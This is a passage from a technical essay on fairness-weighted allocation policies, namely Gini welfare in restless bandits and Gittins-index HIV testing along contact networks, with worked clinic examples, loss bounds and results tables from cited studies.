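The theorem requires that all arms have the same states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities, that serving any arm uses the same amount of each resource, and that swapping the starting states of any two arms gives an equally likely starting situation. Arms may change while they wait, so the result covers restless bandits. Under these conditions, a policy that maximises the plain total and treats arms interchangeably also maximises every generalised Gini function. A policy treats arms interchangeably if swapping two arms' states also swaps their chances of being served.

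The argument starts with any policy, such as one that gives two arms expected values of 10 and 4. Because the arms are identical, swapping their labels in the policy gives values of 4 and 10. Tu and colleagues average how often these two versions take each action in each state, and show that a single policy can produce the averaged frequencies, giving each arm an expected value of 7. With *N* arms, they average over all *N*! relabellings.

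The total is unchanged, but the values are now equal, so with Gini weights of 2/3 and 1/3 the score rises from 6 to 7. A generalised Gini function puts at least as much weight on low values as on high ones, so it can never exceed the average. It equals the average when all values are equal. A policy that achieves the highest possible average and shares it equally is therefore optimal under any such function. The proof extends to other welfare functions that are concave, do not depend on how the arms are labelled, and return *c* when every arm gets *c*. These include suitably scaled versions of α-fairness, a family that ranges from proportional fairness to priority for the worst off.

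The policy must treat people interchangeably. If both people in the clinic had a 0.30 chance of infection, always testing A first would give the highest total, 0.57, but A would get 0.30 and B 0.27. Drawing lots for the first test gives each of them 0.285 and raises the Gini score from 0.280 to 0.285 without lowering the total. However, this parity holds only in expectation, because one of them still has to wait.

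Tu and colleagues tested their approach on identical machines that wear out and compete for a limited number of replacements. They scored each policy with Gini weights that halved from one rank to the next. The results for five machines under two cost structures were:

| Policy | Running costs rise exponentially with wear | Running costs rise quadratically with wear |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Gini optimum | 13.77 | 15.91 |
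| Whittle index | 12.47 | 15.86 |
| Learned policy | 13.28 | 15.86 |
| Fixed rotation | 11.87 | 14.64 |
| Random choice | 8.95 | 11.98 |

The Whittle index is a priority number for restless arms, designed to maximise the plain total. It nearly matched the fair optimum under quadratic costs but fell 9 per cent short under exponential costs. The theorem does not rule out this gap, because it applies only to policies that maximise the total, which the Whittle index does not always do. The learned policy, which Tu and colleagues also trained on the plain average, came within 4 per cent of the fair optimum under both costs. Fixed rotation replaced every machine equally often but did worse than either, since it replaces machines on schedule whether or not they need it.

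Tu and colleagues suggest that patients and taxi drivers can be treated as interchangeable. That may be reasonable within a group whose members look alike in the records. The same averaging argument, applied only to relabellings within the group, shows that its members can receive equal expected values without lowering anyone else's. The conditions usually fail between groups because infection rates, starting states and costs differ, as with the longer court rides for Vietnamese clients in Santa Clara County. A model that leaves out these differences will satisfy the theorem's conditions, but the resulting equality will hold only in the model.

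The result can fail even when the difference is small. In the original clinic, where the probabilities are 0.30 and 0.20, testing A first gives the highest total. With Gini weights of 2/3 and 1/3, that order scores 0.220 and testing B first scores about 0.223, so the fair objective and the plain total have different best policies.

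## Weighting rewards by group while keeping an optimal index policy

When people differ and compete for the same tests, a large enough group weight changes who is tested first, so the designer needs a way to compute the best order for the new reward. If patients' results are independent, the Gittins index still gives that order. The classic theorem doesn't cover HIV testing, where one person's result changes the odds that their partners have HIV. At NeurIPS 2025, Choo and colleagues presented an index policy that is optimal on one class of contact networks, and proposed group weights to make it fairer.

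### Testing along a contact network

In the model, people are the nodes of a graph and sexual contacts are its edges. Each person has an unknown label, positive or negative. The labels have a Markov property: once the clinic knows the results of all of a person's direct contacts, results from people further away in the graph add no information about that person. Testing someone reveals their label and earns a reward, which in the HIV application is 1 for a positive result and 0 for a negative one.

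In each connected part of the network, the clinic first tests a person chosen by a preset rule, for example the person most likely to be infected. After that, it may test only contacts of people it has already tested. The people it may test next form the frontier. Contact tracing works similarly, since a clinic often learns whom to approach from the people it has just seen.

The problem becomes tractable when the network is a forest, that is, when it has no loops. Everyone except the first person in each part then has exactly one "parent", the contact through whom the clinic reached them. Suppose B has two other contacts, C and D. B's result changes the probabilities for both, but once the clinic has that result, testing C reveals nothing more about D. Given the results so far, people on the frontier are therefore independent of one another, and so are the branches of untested people behind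 them.

This kind of problem is a branching bandit, in which using an arm can produce new arms. Gideon Weiss showed in *Branching bandit processes* (1988) that ranking the arms by a Gittins index maximizes the discounted reward. Keller and Oldale (2003), in *Branching bandits*, proved a similar result for searching among multi-stage projects with correlated pay-offs. *Exploring a Branching Structure* (1994), a working paper with nearly the same abstract, used research and development as its example. *Nested search* (2026) describes Keller and Oldale's proof as non-constructive, meaning that it shows an optimal index exists without showing how to calculate it. Choo and colleagues provide a method for calculating it.

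### Computing the index

Suppose B in the two-person clinic has one contact, C. As before, A is positive with probability 0.30 and B with probability 0.20, and the discount factor is 0.9. C is positive with probability 0.8 if B is positive and 0.05 if B is negative. The clinic can test C only after testing B.

B's index is the highest rate of return from B's branch. Testing B alone gives a rate of 0.20. If the clinic tests C only when B is positive, the expected reward is 0.20 + 0.9 × 0.20 × 0.8 = 0.344 and the expected discounted time is 1 + 0.9 × 0.20 = 1.18, which gives a rate of 0.29. Testing C whatever B's result lowers the rate to 0.20. B's index is therefore 0.29, just below A's 0.30, so the clinic starts with A.

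A larger tree has too many stopping rules to list. Choo and colleagues instead work from the ends of the tree back towards the first person, using a hypothetical retirement payment *m* that the clinic can take at any time in exchange for stopping. The best expected value of the branch that starts with person *X*, whose parent had result *b*, is

$$\phi_{X,b}(m)=\max\Big\{m,\ \sum_{v}P(X=v\mid b)\big[r(X,v)+\beta\,\Phi_{\mathrm{Ch}(X),v}(m)\big]\Big\}$$

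Here *v* ranges over the possible results for *X*, *r*(*X*, *v*) is the reward for that result, and Ch(*X*) is the set of contacts that testing *X* makes available. The index is the smallest *m* for which φ = *m*, meaning the clinic is willing to retire at once. The paper gives this condition as φ ≥ *m*, but every *m* satisfies that, so an implementation should use the equality.

The function Φ is the value of having all the new contacts' branches available together, along with the retirement payment. If there are no new contacts, it is simply *m*. Otherwise

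$$\Phi_{S,v}(m)=M-\int_m^{M}\prod_{Y\in S}\frac{\partial\phi_{Y,v}(k)}{\partial k}\,dk,\qquad M=\frac{\bar r}{1-\beta}$$

where *r̄* is an upper limit on the reward from one test. Each derivative in the product is the expected discount factor at the moment when the clinic would give up on *Y*'s branch. The times spent on separate branches add up, so their discount factors multiply.

In the example, C's branch is worth max(*m*, 0.8 + 0.9*m*) after a positive result for B and max(*m*, 0.05 + 0.9*m*) after a negative one. For *m* between 0.5 and 8, the clinic continues to C only after a positive result, so B's branch is worth max(*m*, 0.344 + 0.882*m*). The two expressions in B's maximum are equal at *m* = 2.92. On this scale every index is ten times the rate of return, so A's index is 3.00 and the order doesn't change.

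All these functions consist of straight-line pieces, so a program needs to store only the slopes and the points where they change. The program handles each person once, after that person's contacts. With *n* people and *L* possible labels, its running time grows in proportion to *n*²*L*², so doubling the number of people roughly quadruples the running time. Full dynamic programming is much slower for large problems because its running time grows exponentially.

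### What the simulations found

Choo and colleagues first tried the index policy on random trees. On trees of 10 people, where they could compute the optimum, the policy matched it. On trees of 50 and 100 people, the policy beat random choice, a neural-network learner and a greedy rule that always tests the person most likely to be positive. It was ahead at every point in the run, although the theorem guarantees only that its total discounted reward is optimal.

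They then added up to ten extra contacts to each tree, creating loops. To compute an index, the program extracts a tree from the network and ignores the remaining edges. The policy's advantage over the greedy rule shrank as the number of loops grew, and the policy was no longer optimal in the networks of 10 people.

The HIV experiments used a public archive of contact networks collected in several studies between 1988 and 2001. After cleaning, the HIV network had 643 people, 80 of them infected, and 594 contacts. Choo and colleagues mostly worked with samples of about 300 people and set the discount factor to 0.99. In one experiment, after half the population had been tested, the index policy had found almost all infected people, while the other methods had found about 80 per cent. On one hepatitis network, computing the indices took about 25 seconds and each simulated run of the index policy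 took under 0.1 seconds. Each run of the greedy rule took about 28 minutes because it keeps recalculating infection probabilities.

The "almost all" result comes from favourable conditions. The researchers fitted a model of infection to the archive, used that model to simulate infections, and gave the policies the same model. When they added random errors to the policies' copy, every policy's performance moved closer to that of random testing. The real networks also contain loops, so the optimality theorem doesn't strictly apply to them.

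### Why a fixed weight keeps the guarantee

Choo and colleagues suggest multiplying the reward for a case found in an underserved group by a number α greater than 1. They claim the policy stays optimal on trees, which follows from their theorem. The theorem requires the reward *r*(*X*, *v*) to depend only on the person tested and the label revealed, and to stay within fixed bounds. A weight set in advance for each person meets both conditions. It doesn't change the infection probabilities or the network, so the branches on the frontier remain independent, and the same recursion computes the index for the new rewards.

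The formula printed in the paper, however, has a different effect. It sets the reward to *b* · α · 𝕀, where *b* is 1 for a positive result and 𝕀 is 1 for protected people and 0 for everyone else. A case outside the protected group would earn nothing, and the clinic would have no reason to test an unprotected person except to reach protected contacts. The size of α would not matter either, because it multiplies every non-zero reward alike. Since the text speaks of giving protected people extra weight, the formula that matches it is

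$$r(X,b)=b\,\big[1+(\alpha-1)\,\mathbb{I}_{\text{protected}}(X)\big]$$

which gives α for a protected case and 1 for any other.

A programmer also has to raise the limit *r̄* from 1 to α. With a weight of 2, C's index after a positive result for B is 16 on the retirement scale, above the original maximum of 10. If the clinic learns each person's group only when it tests them, the designer can make group part of the label. With two groups, this raises the number of labels from two to four, which quadruples the bound on running time.

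As in the two-person clinic, the guarantee covers the weighted reward, not the number of cases found. It also applies only after the preset rule has picked the first person in each part of the network. If that rule uses infection probability, the weight doesn't affect who is picked, and a protected person four contacts away from the starting person must wait until the clinic has tested everyone on the path between them. The designer can choose a different starting person and the index policy will still be optimal from there, but the theorem doesn't establish which starting person is best.

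Choo and colleagues also write that weighting will "maintain empirical performance on general graphs", but this is a conjecture, since all their experiments gave the same reward for every case regardless of group. In the same passage, they mention equal testing probabilities and weights that change as results arrive, but the theorem covers neither.

### Small weights can have large effects in a network

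In the two-person clinic, the weight on group 2 had to reach 1.5 before B went first. With C in the network, a much smaller weight is enough. If B and C both belong to group 2, a weight α multiplies every reward in B's branch, so the branch's index becomes 0.2915α, which passes A's 0.30 at a weight of about 1.03. If only B belongs to group 2, the index is (0.20α + 0.144)/1.18, which passes 0.30 at a weight of 1.05.

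The threshold is low because B's index already includes the chance of finding C. A clinic that uses a rule looking one step ahead would still need a weight of 1.5, since it compares only the expected rewards of the next test. At a weight of 1.2 on B and C, the two methods therefore choose differently:

| First test | Cases found, group 1 | Cases found, group 2 | Total | Weighted total (1.2 on group 2) |
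|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (one-step rule) | 0.300 | 0.342 | 0.642 | 0.710 |
| B (index policy) | 0.265 | 0.376 | 0.641 | 0.716 |

All the numbers are expected discounted values. In the second row, the clinic tests C next if B is positive and A next if B is negative. Group 2 gains 0.034 and group 1 loses 0.035, so the weight shifts benefit between the groups and lowers the total by only about 0.001. A designer who tuned the weight using the one-step rule and then switched to the index policy would move people the designer did not intend to move.

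Even without a network, looking only one step ahead can lead to the wrong choice. Scully and Terenin give an example in which a searcher holds an offer worth 10 and can open either of two boxes at a cost of 1 each, keeping only the best prize. The first box contains 14 with probability 1/2, and the second contains 18 with probability 1/5. If the searcher could open only one box, the first would give the larger expected gain after the cost, 1 against 0.6. But the second box has the higher Gittins index, 13 against 12. Opening it first gives a total expected value of 11.4, compared with 11.3 for the opposite order.

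The weight can also benefit people outside the protected group. Suppose C is protected and B is not. B's index is then (0.20 + 0.144α)/1.18, which exceeds A's when α is above about 1.07. Above that weight, the clinic tests B before A because it can reach C only through B, even though neither A nor B is protected and A is more likely to be infected. This order follows from the objective, but staff who have to explain it to A should know the reason.

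### How much a weighted policy can lose

A designer can limit the damage from a weight before running any simulation. Let *C*₁(π) and *C*₂(π) be the expected discounted numbers of cases that policy π finds in the unprotected and protected groups, and let *V*(π) be their sum. Let π₀ be the best policy without weights and π_α the best policy when protected cases count α times, with α above 1. Since π_α is the best for the weighted reward,

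$$C_1(\pi_\alpha)+\alpha C_2(\pi_\alpha)\ \ge\ C_1(\pi_0)+\alpha C_2(\pi_0)$$

Dividing the weighted reward by α can only understate the number of cases found, because it leaves the protected cases as they were and shrinks the others. This gives

$$V(\pi_\alpha)\ \ge\ \frac{C_1(\pi_\alpha)+\alpha C_2(\pi_\alpha)}{\alpha}\ \ge\ \frac{C_1(\pi_0)+\alpha C_2(\pi_0)}{\alpha}\ \ge\ \frac{V(\pi_0)}{\alpha}$$

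The weighted policy therefore keeps at least 1/α of the best unweighted value. It loses at most a third of the discounted cases with a weight of 1.5, and at most half with a weight of 2. The argument works only if rewards are never negative, so it does not apply directly if the programme subtracts a cost for each test. With several groups, the guaranteed share is the smallest weight divided by the largest.

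The loss is usually much smaller than the bound allows. In the two-person clinic at α = 1.5, testing B first keeps 0.47 of a possible 0.48, about 98 per cent, while the bound guarantees only 67 per cent. But the loss can reach the bound if the clinic has a single kit. A and B tie at α = 1.5, and if the clinic chooses B, it expects to find 0.20 cases instead of 0.30, two thirds as many.

Rearranging the first inequality gives a tighter limit:

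$$V(\pi_0)-V(\pi_\alpha)\ \le\ (\alpha-1)\,\big[C_2(\pi_\alpha)-C_2(\pi_0)\big]$$

The total falls by at most α − 1 times the protected group's gain. In the two-person clinic at α = 1.5, moving B to the front raises group 2's cases from 0.18 to 0.20, a gain of 0.02. The limit is therefore 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01, and the total falls by exactly that amount. At α = 2 the limit rises to 0.02, but the total still falls by only 0.01 because the order is the same.

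The left-hand side cannot be negative, since π₀ has the highest total, so the protected group's expected number of cases found never falls when its weight rises above 1. Adding the protected group's gain to both sides shows that the other group has at most α fewer cases found for each extra case found in the protected group. If a health department sets α to 2, the other group therefore loses at most two found cases for each one the protected group gains, averaged over the whole change in policy.

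The inequalities compare optimal policies from the same set of permitted policies, so they also hold for a fixed number of kits or a network with loops. If the programme's policy falls short of the best weighted reward by ε, the limit on the net loss grows by ε. The protected group may then even do worse than it would without the weight, because the shortfall can outweigh the group's gain from the weight.

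### Indices that scale and greedy rules that survive

If all of an arm's rewards share the same weight, its index doesn't have to be recomputed. The Gittins index is expected reward divided by expected time, so multiplying every reward by α multiplies the index by α. A clinic with independent patients can keep one table of indices and multiply each entry by the patient's group weight. In a network, this shortcut works only when everyone in a branch belongs to the same group, and the clinic has to run the recursion again for mixed branches. For example, if B's weight is 1.2 and C's is 1, B's correct index is 0.325, but multiplying the old index by 1.2 would give 0.350.

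The Whittle index scales in the same way. It is the extra reward for leaving an arm idle that would make the decision-maker indifferent between using the arm and leaving it idle. If all the arm's rewards double, including any it earns while idle, this extra reward must double too. Ranking arms by weighted index therefore gives the same order as applying the Whittle method to the weighted problem. The resulting policy is not guaranteed to be optimal, because the Whittle method can be suboptimal even without weights.

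Some programmes use a greedy rule because it provably does reasonably well. The proof relies on adaptive submodularity, a form of diminishing returns in which the expected benefit of an action never rises as the decision-maker learns more. If extra actions also never do harm, the greedy rule achieves at least 1 − 1/*e* (about 63 per cent) of the best possible value for a fixed number of actions.

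Group weights preserve this guarantee if the weights are positive and each group's objective has diminishing returns. The benefit of an action is then a weighted sum of benefits that never rise as more actions are taken, so the sum never rises either. The greedy rule obtains at least 63 per cent of the best *weighted* value. By the argument above, it also finds at least 63/α per cent of the maximum possible number of cases, or 42 per cent when α is 1.5.

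A total with diminishing returns can lose that property when groups are weighted. Suppose a clinic can hold two outreach events. One person in group 1 will get a diagnosis at whichever event comes first. One person in group 2 needs a screening test at one event and a confirmatory test at the other. Without weights, each event adds one diagnosis, which satisfies diminishing returns. If the case in group 2 counts double, the first event adds 1 and the second adds 2, so returns increase and the greedy guarantee no longer applies.

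Choo and colleagues point out that HIV testing along a network lacks diminishing returns even before weighting. In the example above, the expected benefit of testing C rises from 0.20 before the clinic knows B's result to 0.80 after B tests positive. They therefore needed an index because they couldn't rely on the simpler greedy guarantee.

### Networks that the clinic discovers as it tests

The recursion requires the whole contact network to be known in advance, but the clinic usually learns of contacts as patients refer them. Kangaslahti and colleagues therefore simulate how the network might continue beyond the people already known. A statistical model trained on other networks draws further contacts and their characteristics for each person on the frontier. The program computes the Gittins indices in each of 24 simulated networks, averages them for each person, and selects the person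 with the highest average for testing.

They evaluated the method on archive data covering 778 people, 11.3 per cent of them with HIV, after removing contacts to form a forest. When the clinic could test a quarter of the people, the method found about 15 per cent more cases than the best competing rule, which ranked people by their individual characteristics. The scores below measure discounted reward on a normalised scale:

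| Method | After testing 25% | After testing 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.389 | 0.598 |
| Contacts of positive people first | 0.473 | 0.622 |
| Individual risk score | 0.526 | 0.682 |
| Averaged indices | 0.617 | 0.737 |
| Index policy with the full network | 0.809 | 0.962 |

The last row is an upper limit because that policy had access to the whole network and its infection model was also trained on the test data. The gap between the last two rows suggests how much of the earlier "almost all" result depends on information a clinic would not have.

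Designers can add group weights to this method by changing the rewards in each simulated network, but averaging the indices is a heuristic. Suppose B has one contact, C, with probability one half and no contacts otherwise, and the clinic learns which is true when it tests B. The average of the two indices is (0.292 + 0.200)/2 = 0.246. The correct index accounts for the uncertainty in a single calculation, (0.20 + 0.072)/(1 + 0.09) = 0.250. A clinic that used the average would test an unrelated person with an infection probability of 0.248 before B, when it should test B first.

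Weiss's theorem suggests that exact optimality is possible here in principle. In his model, each arm has a type, and using an arm of one type produces random numbers of new arms of each type. The decision-maker needs to know the probabilities, but not which arms will appear. A clinic could define types by group, risk factors and the referring person's result, and give each type a fixed weight without losing the guarantee. In practice, the probabilities would be hard to estimate. Kangaslahti and colleagues had 72 yes-or-no characteristics per person but only 778 people, far too few to estimate referral patterns for every combination.

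Clinics may also have to decide how many referral vouchers to give each person. Pan, Choo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Adaptive Multi-Round Allocation with Stochastic Arrivals* that a greedy rule maximises the expected number of recruits in a single round. The value of giving someone an ℓ-th voucher is the probability that they would recruit at least ℓ people, which never increases with ℓ. A fixed weight on each recruiter preserves that pattern. Suppose two vouchers are available, one person's first two are worth 0.9 and 0.7, and another person's first is worth 0.6. The first person should get both. A weight of 1.25 on the second person raises the 0.6 to 0.75, so each person gets one.

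Weighting is more complicated over several rounds. Pan and colleagues decide how many vouchers to hold back using an approximate value that depends only on the remaining budget and the number of people on the frontier. They assume that recruits resemble the general population, whoever recruited them. If people mostly recruit within their own group, a weighted version would need a separate count for each group, which makes the calculation larger.

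Referral records may also be a poor guide to who is at risk, because people refer friends as well as sexual partners and can accept only one referral. Kangaslahti, van Heerden and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Scalable Network-Based Interventions for HIV Treatment and Prevention via R2C-Agent*, infer possible contact networks from referrals and use them to allocate treatment support or preventive medication. Not knowing the true contacts leads to extra infections. In simulations, their method reduced the total of these across all budget levels by 55 per cent for treatment and 29 per cent for prevention, compared with the best alternative for each. But they warn that minimising average infections can divert resources from people in small, isolated parts of a network.

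The Gittins index has the same tendency. B's index is 0.29 with a contact and 0.20 without one, although B's own risk is the same in both cases. An isolated person with a 0.20 chance of infection would need a weight of 1.46 to tie with B. If stigma makes members of a protected group less willing to name their contacts, the index will rank them lower for that reason alone, and part of any group weight will offset this effect.

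## Weights that break the guarantee

When a weight is set in advance, each patient's reward stays the same while they wait for a test. Many fairness proposals instead adjust the weight in response to events, for example by raising it when a group falls behind. An index policy may then no longer be optimal, even if patients are independent and their health doesn't change.

### The waiting-arm test

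The index theorem requires an arm's reward to stay fixed while the arm waits, whatever happens to the other arms. A designer can check any proposed weight against this condition, and the theorem doesn't apply if the weight fails.

A catch-up weight fails this test. Suppose a case counts as 1 while the patient's group is level or behind in cases found, and as 0.5 once that group is ahead. Three people have independent infections: A1 and A2 in group 1, and C in group 2. A2 is positive with probability 0.9 and C with probability 0.8, so A2 ranks above C at the start. The clinic then tests A1, and the best order for the other two depends on the result:

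| A1's result | Value of testing A2 now | Value of testing C now | Total, A2 then C | Total, C then A2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.62 | 1.61 |
| Positive | 0.45 | 0.80 | 1.17 | 1.53 |

The totals are expected rewards with a discount factor of 0.9. If A1 is positive, group 1 moves ahead and A2's test is worth half as much, although nothing about A2 or C has changed. An index computed from each person alone would give A2 and C the same numbers in both rows, so it would rank them the same way in both and could not follow the best policy.

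The loss can still be small. A clinic that always tests C before A2 loses 0.01, and only when A1 is negative. One that always tests A2 first loses 0.36 when A1 is positive. Scully and Terenin recount that Lattimore has called the setting where the index is optimal the "miraculous case", but their examples include problems outside that setting where an index rule does very well.

The theorem holds because swapping the order of two arms changes when their rewards arrive but not their size. A weight may therefore depend on a person's own record. For example, a clinic could count a second infection in the same person at half the value of the first, because that value changes only when the clinic tests that person.

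A weight that depends on the calendar usually breaks the guarantee. Suppose a health department announces that cases in group 2 will count double from tomorrow. The clinic has one patient in group 2 with a 0.40 chance of infection and one in group 1 with a 0.30 chance. Testing the group 2 patient today and the other tomorrow is worth 0.40 + 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.67, while the reverse order is worth 0.30 + 0.9 × 0.80 = 1.02. The best policy therefore delays the patient the weight was supposed to help. A schedule that changes everyone's weight by the same factor each day is an exception, because it only alters the discount factor.

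### Results from elsewhere in the network

Choo and colleagues suggest that their method allows "dynamic reweighting or calibration as more data is revealed". Updating infection probabilities is harmless in a network without loops, because the branches on the frontier stay independent. But re-estimating a group's weight affects everyone in the group at once. A positive result in one part of a city could raise the value of testing an unconnected person in another part, so the weight fails the waiting-arm test.

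A designer who expects the weight to move only a little can still get a guarantee by computing the indices with a fixed weight. Suppose group 1 has a weight of 1 and group 2's weight always stays between *l* and *h*. If the clinic fixes group 2's weight at *l* and rewards are never negative, the index policy earns at least *l*/*h* of the best possible reward, by the same reasoning as the earlier 1/α limit. That is 83 per cent for a weight that moves between 1.5 and 1.8, but only 50 per cent for the catch-up weight, which moves between 0.5 and 1.

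Loops in the contact network break the guarantee even without a fairness weight. Suppose B has tested positive and has two contacts, C and D, who are also contacts of each other. C and D each have a 0.5 chance of infection, but D's chance is 0.8 if C is positive and 0.2 if C is negative. The program drops the link between C and D to compute the indices. If C then tests negative, the program still gives D a 0.5 chance and ranks D ahead of an unrelated person with a 0.4 chance, although D's true chance is now 0.2.

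The program can drop many links. The HIV sample that Choo and colleagues used has 302 people and 351 links between them, in 65 separate parts. A network with that many people and parts but no loops would have 237 links, so the program drops 114, or about a third. Their chlamydia sample has no loops, so the theorem covers it. Merging C and D into a single arm doesn't restore the guarantee, because the clinic would then have to choose whom to test within the arm. Scully and Terenin explain that selecting among arms with internal choices is harder than the problem the Gittins index solves.

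### Welfare functions of group totals

Some designers would rather state what a good final result looks like than choose a weight. A welfare function does this by turning the two groups' totals into one score. Common choices are the smaller total (the max-min objective), the product of the totals (Nash welfare) and a generalised Gini function. Suppose the clinic has found 3 cases in group 1 and 5 in group 2:

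| Welfare function | Current score | Gain from a case in group 1 | Gain from a case in group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller total | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Product | 15 | 5 | 3 |
| Gini, weights 2/3 and 1/3 | 3.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

If the totals were 5 and 3, the gains would swap. The value of testing a person therefore depends on their group's current total, and all three functions fail the waiting-arm test.

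The Gini function in the table closely resembles the catch-up weight. Under both, a case in the group that is behind counts twice as much as a case in the group that is ahead. But when the groups are level, the Gini function gives a new case the lower value and the catch-up weight gives it the higher one. If A1, A2 and C are all positive and we ignore discounting, the Gini function, with its higher value scaled to 1, gives a total of 2 in any order. The catch-up weight gives 2.5 if the clinic finds A1, A2 and then C, but 3 if it finds C between the other two. Alternating between groups can therefore raise the catch-up total even when the final number of cases found in each group is the same.

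A designer who cares only about final totals can avoid this with a reward proposed by Kim, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *AETDICE*. If *x* is the vector of group totals so far and a test adds Δ to it, the reward for the test is

$$W(x+\Delta)-W(x)$$

where *W* is the welfare function. Over a programme with a fixed number of tests and no discounting, the intermediate terms cancel as they do with potentials, which leaves the welfare of the final totals, up to a constant.

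As with parity, the designer must decide whether to apply *W* to expected totals or to the totals of each run. Kim and colleagues use an example equivalent to a choice among three plans, which find 9 and 1, 4 and 4, or 1 and 9 cases in the two groups. Tossing a coin between the uneven plans gives expected totals of 5 and 5, whose product of 25 is the best available, but the product in every run is 9. A designer who wants the highest expected product should choose the even plan, whose product is always 16, although it finds 8 cases instead of 10. No fixed weights would select that plan, because one of the uneven plans always has a higher weighted total.

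Fan, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, prefer to score actual runs, so that a policy does not count as fair when every run is unfair. Pardeshi, Foubert and Singh (2026), in *Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation*, score expected benefits because, in their setting, so few people receive anything in each round that the product of actual benefits would nearly always be zero. They add that when a programme repeats the same lottery many times, each person's average benefit approaches the expected one. That argument applies better to weekly tutoring slots than to a test that each person receives once.

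### Adding the totals to the state

Both the catch-up weight and the reward based on *W* become ordinary rewards once the state includes the group totals. In the example with A2 and C, the state would record that both are untested and that group 1 is ahead by one. Dynamic programming can then find the optimal policy.

With two groups of 150 people, this repair multiplies the number of states by up to 151², or 22,801, because each total can take 151 values. If everyone within a group has the same risk and infections are independent, the clinic would otherwise need to track only how many people it has tested in each group, which takes 22,801 states. Adding the totals raises this to about 132 million, which a computer can still handle. The increase is smaller than the full factor because the number of cases cannot exceed the number of tests. For the catch-up weight, the smaller total and the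 Gini function, the clinic needs to add only the gap between the totals, which has 301 possible values, so 6.9 million states are enough.

If everyone has a different risk, the state must also record who is still untested, and 300 people give 2³⁰⁰ combinations. When the whole group shares a total, the index can no longer treat each person separately, and losing that shortcut matters far more than the factor of 22,801.

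Treating every person as a separate group is harder still. Fan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the highest product of individual totals unless P = NP, because such an algorithm could also divide indivisible goods among people, a problem already known to be hard. Their learning method keeps a running record of each person's rewards and picks the action with the highest estimated final welfare. It converges, and it beat fixed weights in two simulated environments, but the resulting policy may not be optimal.

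A long programme can keep the record bounded by discounting old allocations. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* multiplies the record by a factor γ at each step before adding the latest benefit. If no benefit exceeds 1, the record cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, that limit is 100, and an allocation's contribution to the record halves after about 69 steps.

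The study tested this on ten simulated recipients who shared two resources per step, two of whom could consistently benefit more than the rest. A learning algorithm with full memory produced fair allocations in programmes of up to 500 steps. At 10,000 steps, it did no better than an algorithm with no memory, while fading memory still worked. All versions trained for one million steps, which is only 100 runs of the longest programme, so more training might have helped full memory. Fading also changes the goal, since a group that was neglected long ago gradually loses its claim to compensation.

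### Returning to fixed weights

The enlarged state is unnecessary if the designer applies a concave welfare function to expected totals. Suppose the clinic may choose at random among policies, and let *x** be the best achievable pair of expected totals. If *W* is smooth, moving from *x** towards any other achievable pair *x* cannot increase it, so

$$\sum_g \frac{\partial W}{\partial x_g}(x^*)\,(x_g-x^*_g)\le 0$$

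This means *x** also maximises a weighted sum of the groups' totals, with weights equal to the slopes of *W* at *x**. Because these weights are constant, they pass the waiting-arm test. If the original problem meets the conditions of the index theorem, an index policy is therefore optimal for the weighted sum.

The two-person clinic shows why the designer may still need to randomise. Testing A first gives the groups 0.30 and 0.18 expected discounted cases, and testing B first gives 0.27 and 0.20. Both products are 0.054. Choosing the order by a fair coin toss gives 0.285 and 0.19, with a slightly higher product of 0.05415. The slope of the product with respect to one group's total is the other group's total, so group 2's weight relative to group 1's is 0.285/0.19 = 1.5. The two orders tie at exactly this weight, so the clinic cannot infer from the weight alone that it should toss a coin.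 A program that always breaks ties the same way would miss the best outcome, though here by only 0.3 per cent.

Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues prove in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (2021) that this problem is general. Every fixed reward has an optimal policy that doesn't randomise, but some concave objectives can be maximised only by randomising. They therefore solve a series of ordinary problems with fixed rewards. In one version, the weights in each round are the objective's slopes at the average result so far. The final policy picks one of the solutions at random and follows it for the whole run.

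In the clinic, suppose the initial policy tests A first. The slopes at 0.30 and 0.18 give group 2 a relative weight of 1.67, so the next solution tests B first. Averaging the two policies gives 0.285 and 0.19, which lowers the weight to 1.5. Further rounds keep the mix of the two policies close to half and half. These weights resemble catch-up weights, but they change only between planning rounds and stay fixed during each run, so the index remains optimal for each solution. With suitable algorithms, the error falls in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds, so halving the error takes about four times as many rounds.

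The smaller-total objective has no single slope when the groups' expected totals are equal, but some pair of fixed weights still supports the optimum. When the totals are unequal, its slope is zero for the better-off group, so a programme needs to give that group a small positive weight to avoid wasting tests. Hard constraints can also require random mixing.

Tu and colleagues give an exact linear programme for the Gini function of expected totals. It has to cover every combination of the arms' states, which means about 3.5 billion combinations for 20 arms with three states each. For identical arms, maximising the plain total is enough, so this difficulty mainly affects allocation programmes whose groups differ.

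### Splitting a budget among restless groups

Restless arms fail the waiting-arm test from the start, because they change while they wait. *Equitable Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Killian, Jain and colleagues, 2023) studies them with max-min and product objectives. Its motivating example is a diabetes programme that can send out only a few glucose monitors each month. Monitors help one group quickly and another more slowly, while a third group improves without them. Maximising the unweighted total reward would neglect the slower group, and giving each group an equal share would waste monitors on the third.

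Their method divides the budget among groups and then uses the Whittle index within each group, where the objective is still a plain sum. For the max-min objective, it gives each successive unit of budget to the group with the lowest estimated average outcome. For the product objective, it gives each unit to the group whose value would rise by the largest proportion.

In one of their examples, a budget of *b* gives one group a value of 2*b* + 1 and another a value of 4(*b* + 1). With two units to share, maximizing the total gives both units to the second group, for values of 1 and 12. Max-min gives both to the first group, for values of 5 and 4. Maximizing the product gives each group one unit, for values of 3 and 8.

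The product objective also favours small groups, since one extra success is a larger proportional gain for a group that has 5 than for one that has 50. Dividing each group's value by its size doesn't help because the proportions stay the same. Killian and colleagues instead add copies of members to the smaller groups until all groups are the same size, solve that problem, and scale the budgets back. This relies on a conjecture about how value grows with group size, which their simulations supported.

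They compared the resulting policies with a Whittle policy for the plain total, over 20 rounds and 25 random seeds. Inequality here is the Gini index of the groups' average outcomes, where lower is more equal:

| Simulation | People | Interventions per round | Inequality | Loss in total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial population | 100 | 20 | 20 times lower (max-min), 10 times lower (product) | Almost none |
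| Maternal health programme | 200 | 60 | 2 to 4 times lower | At most 15% |
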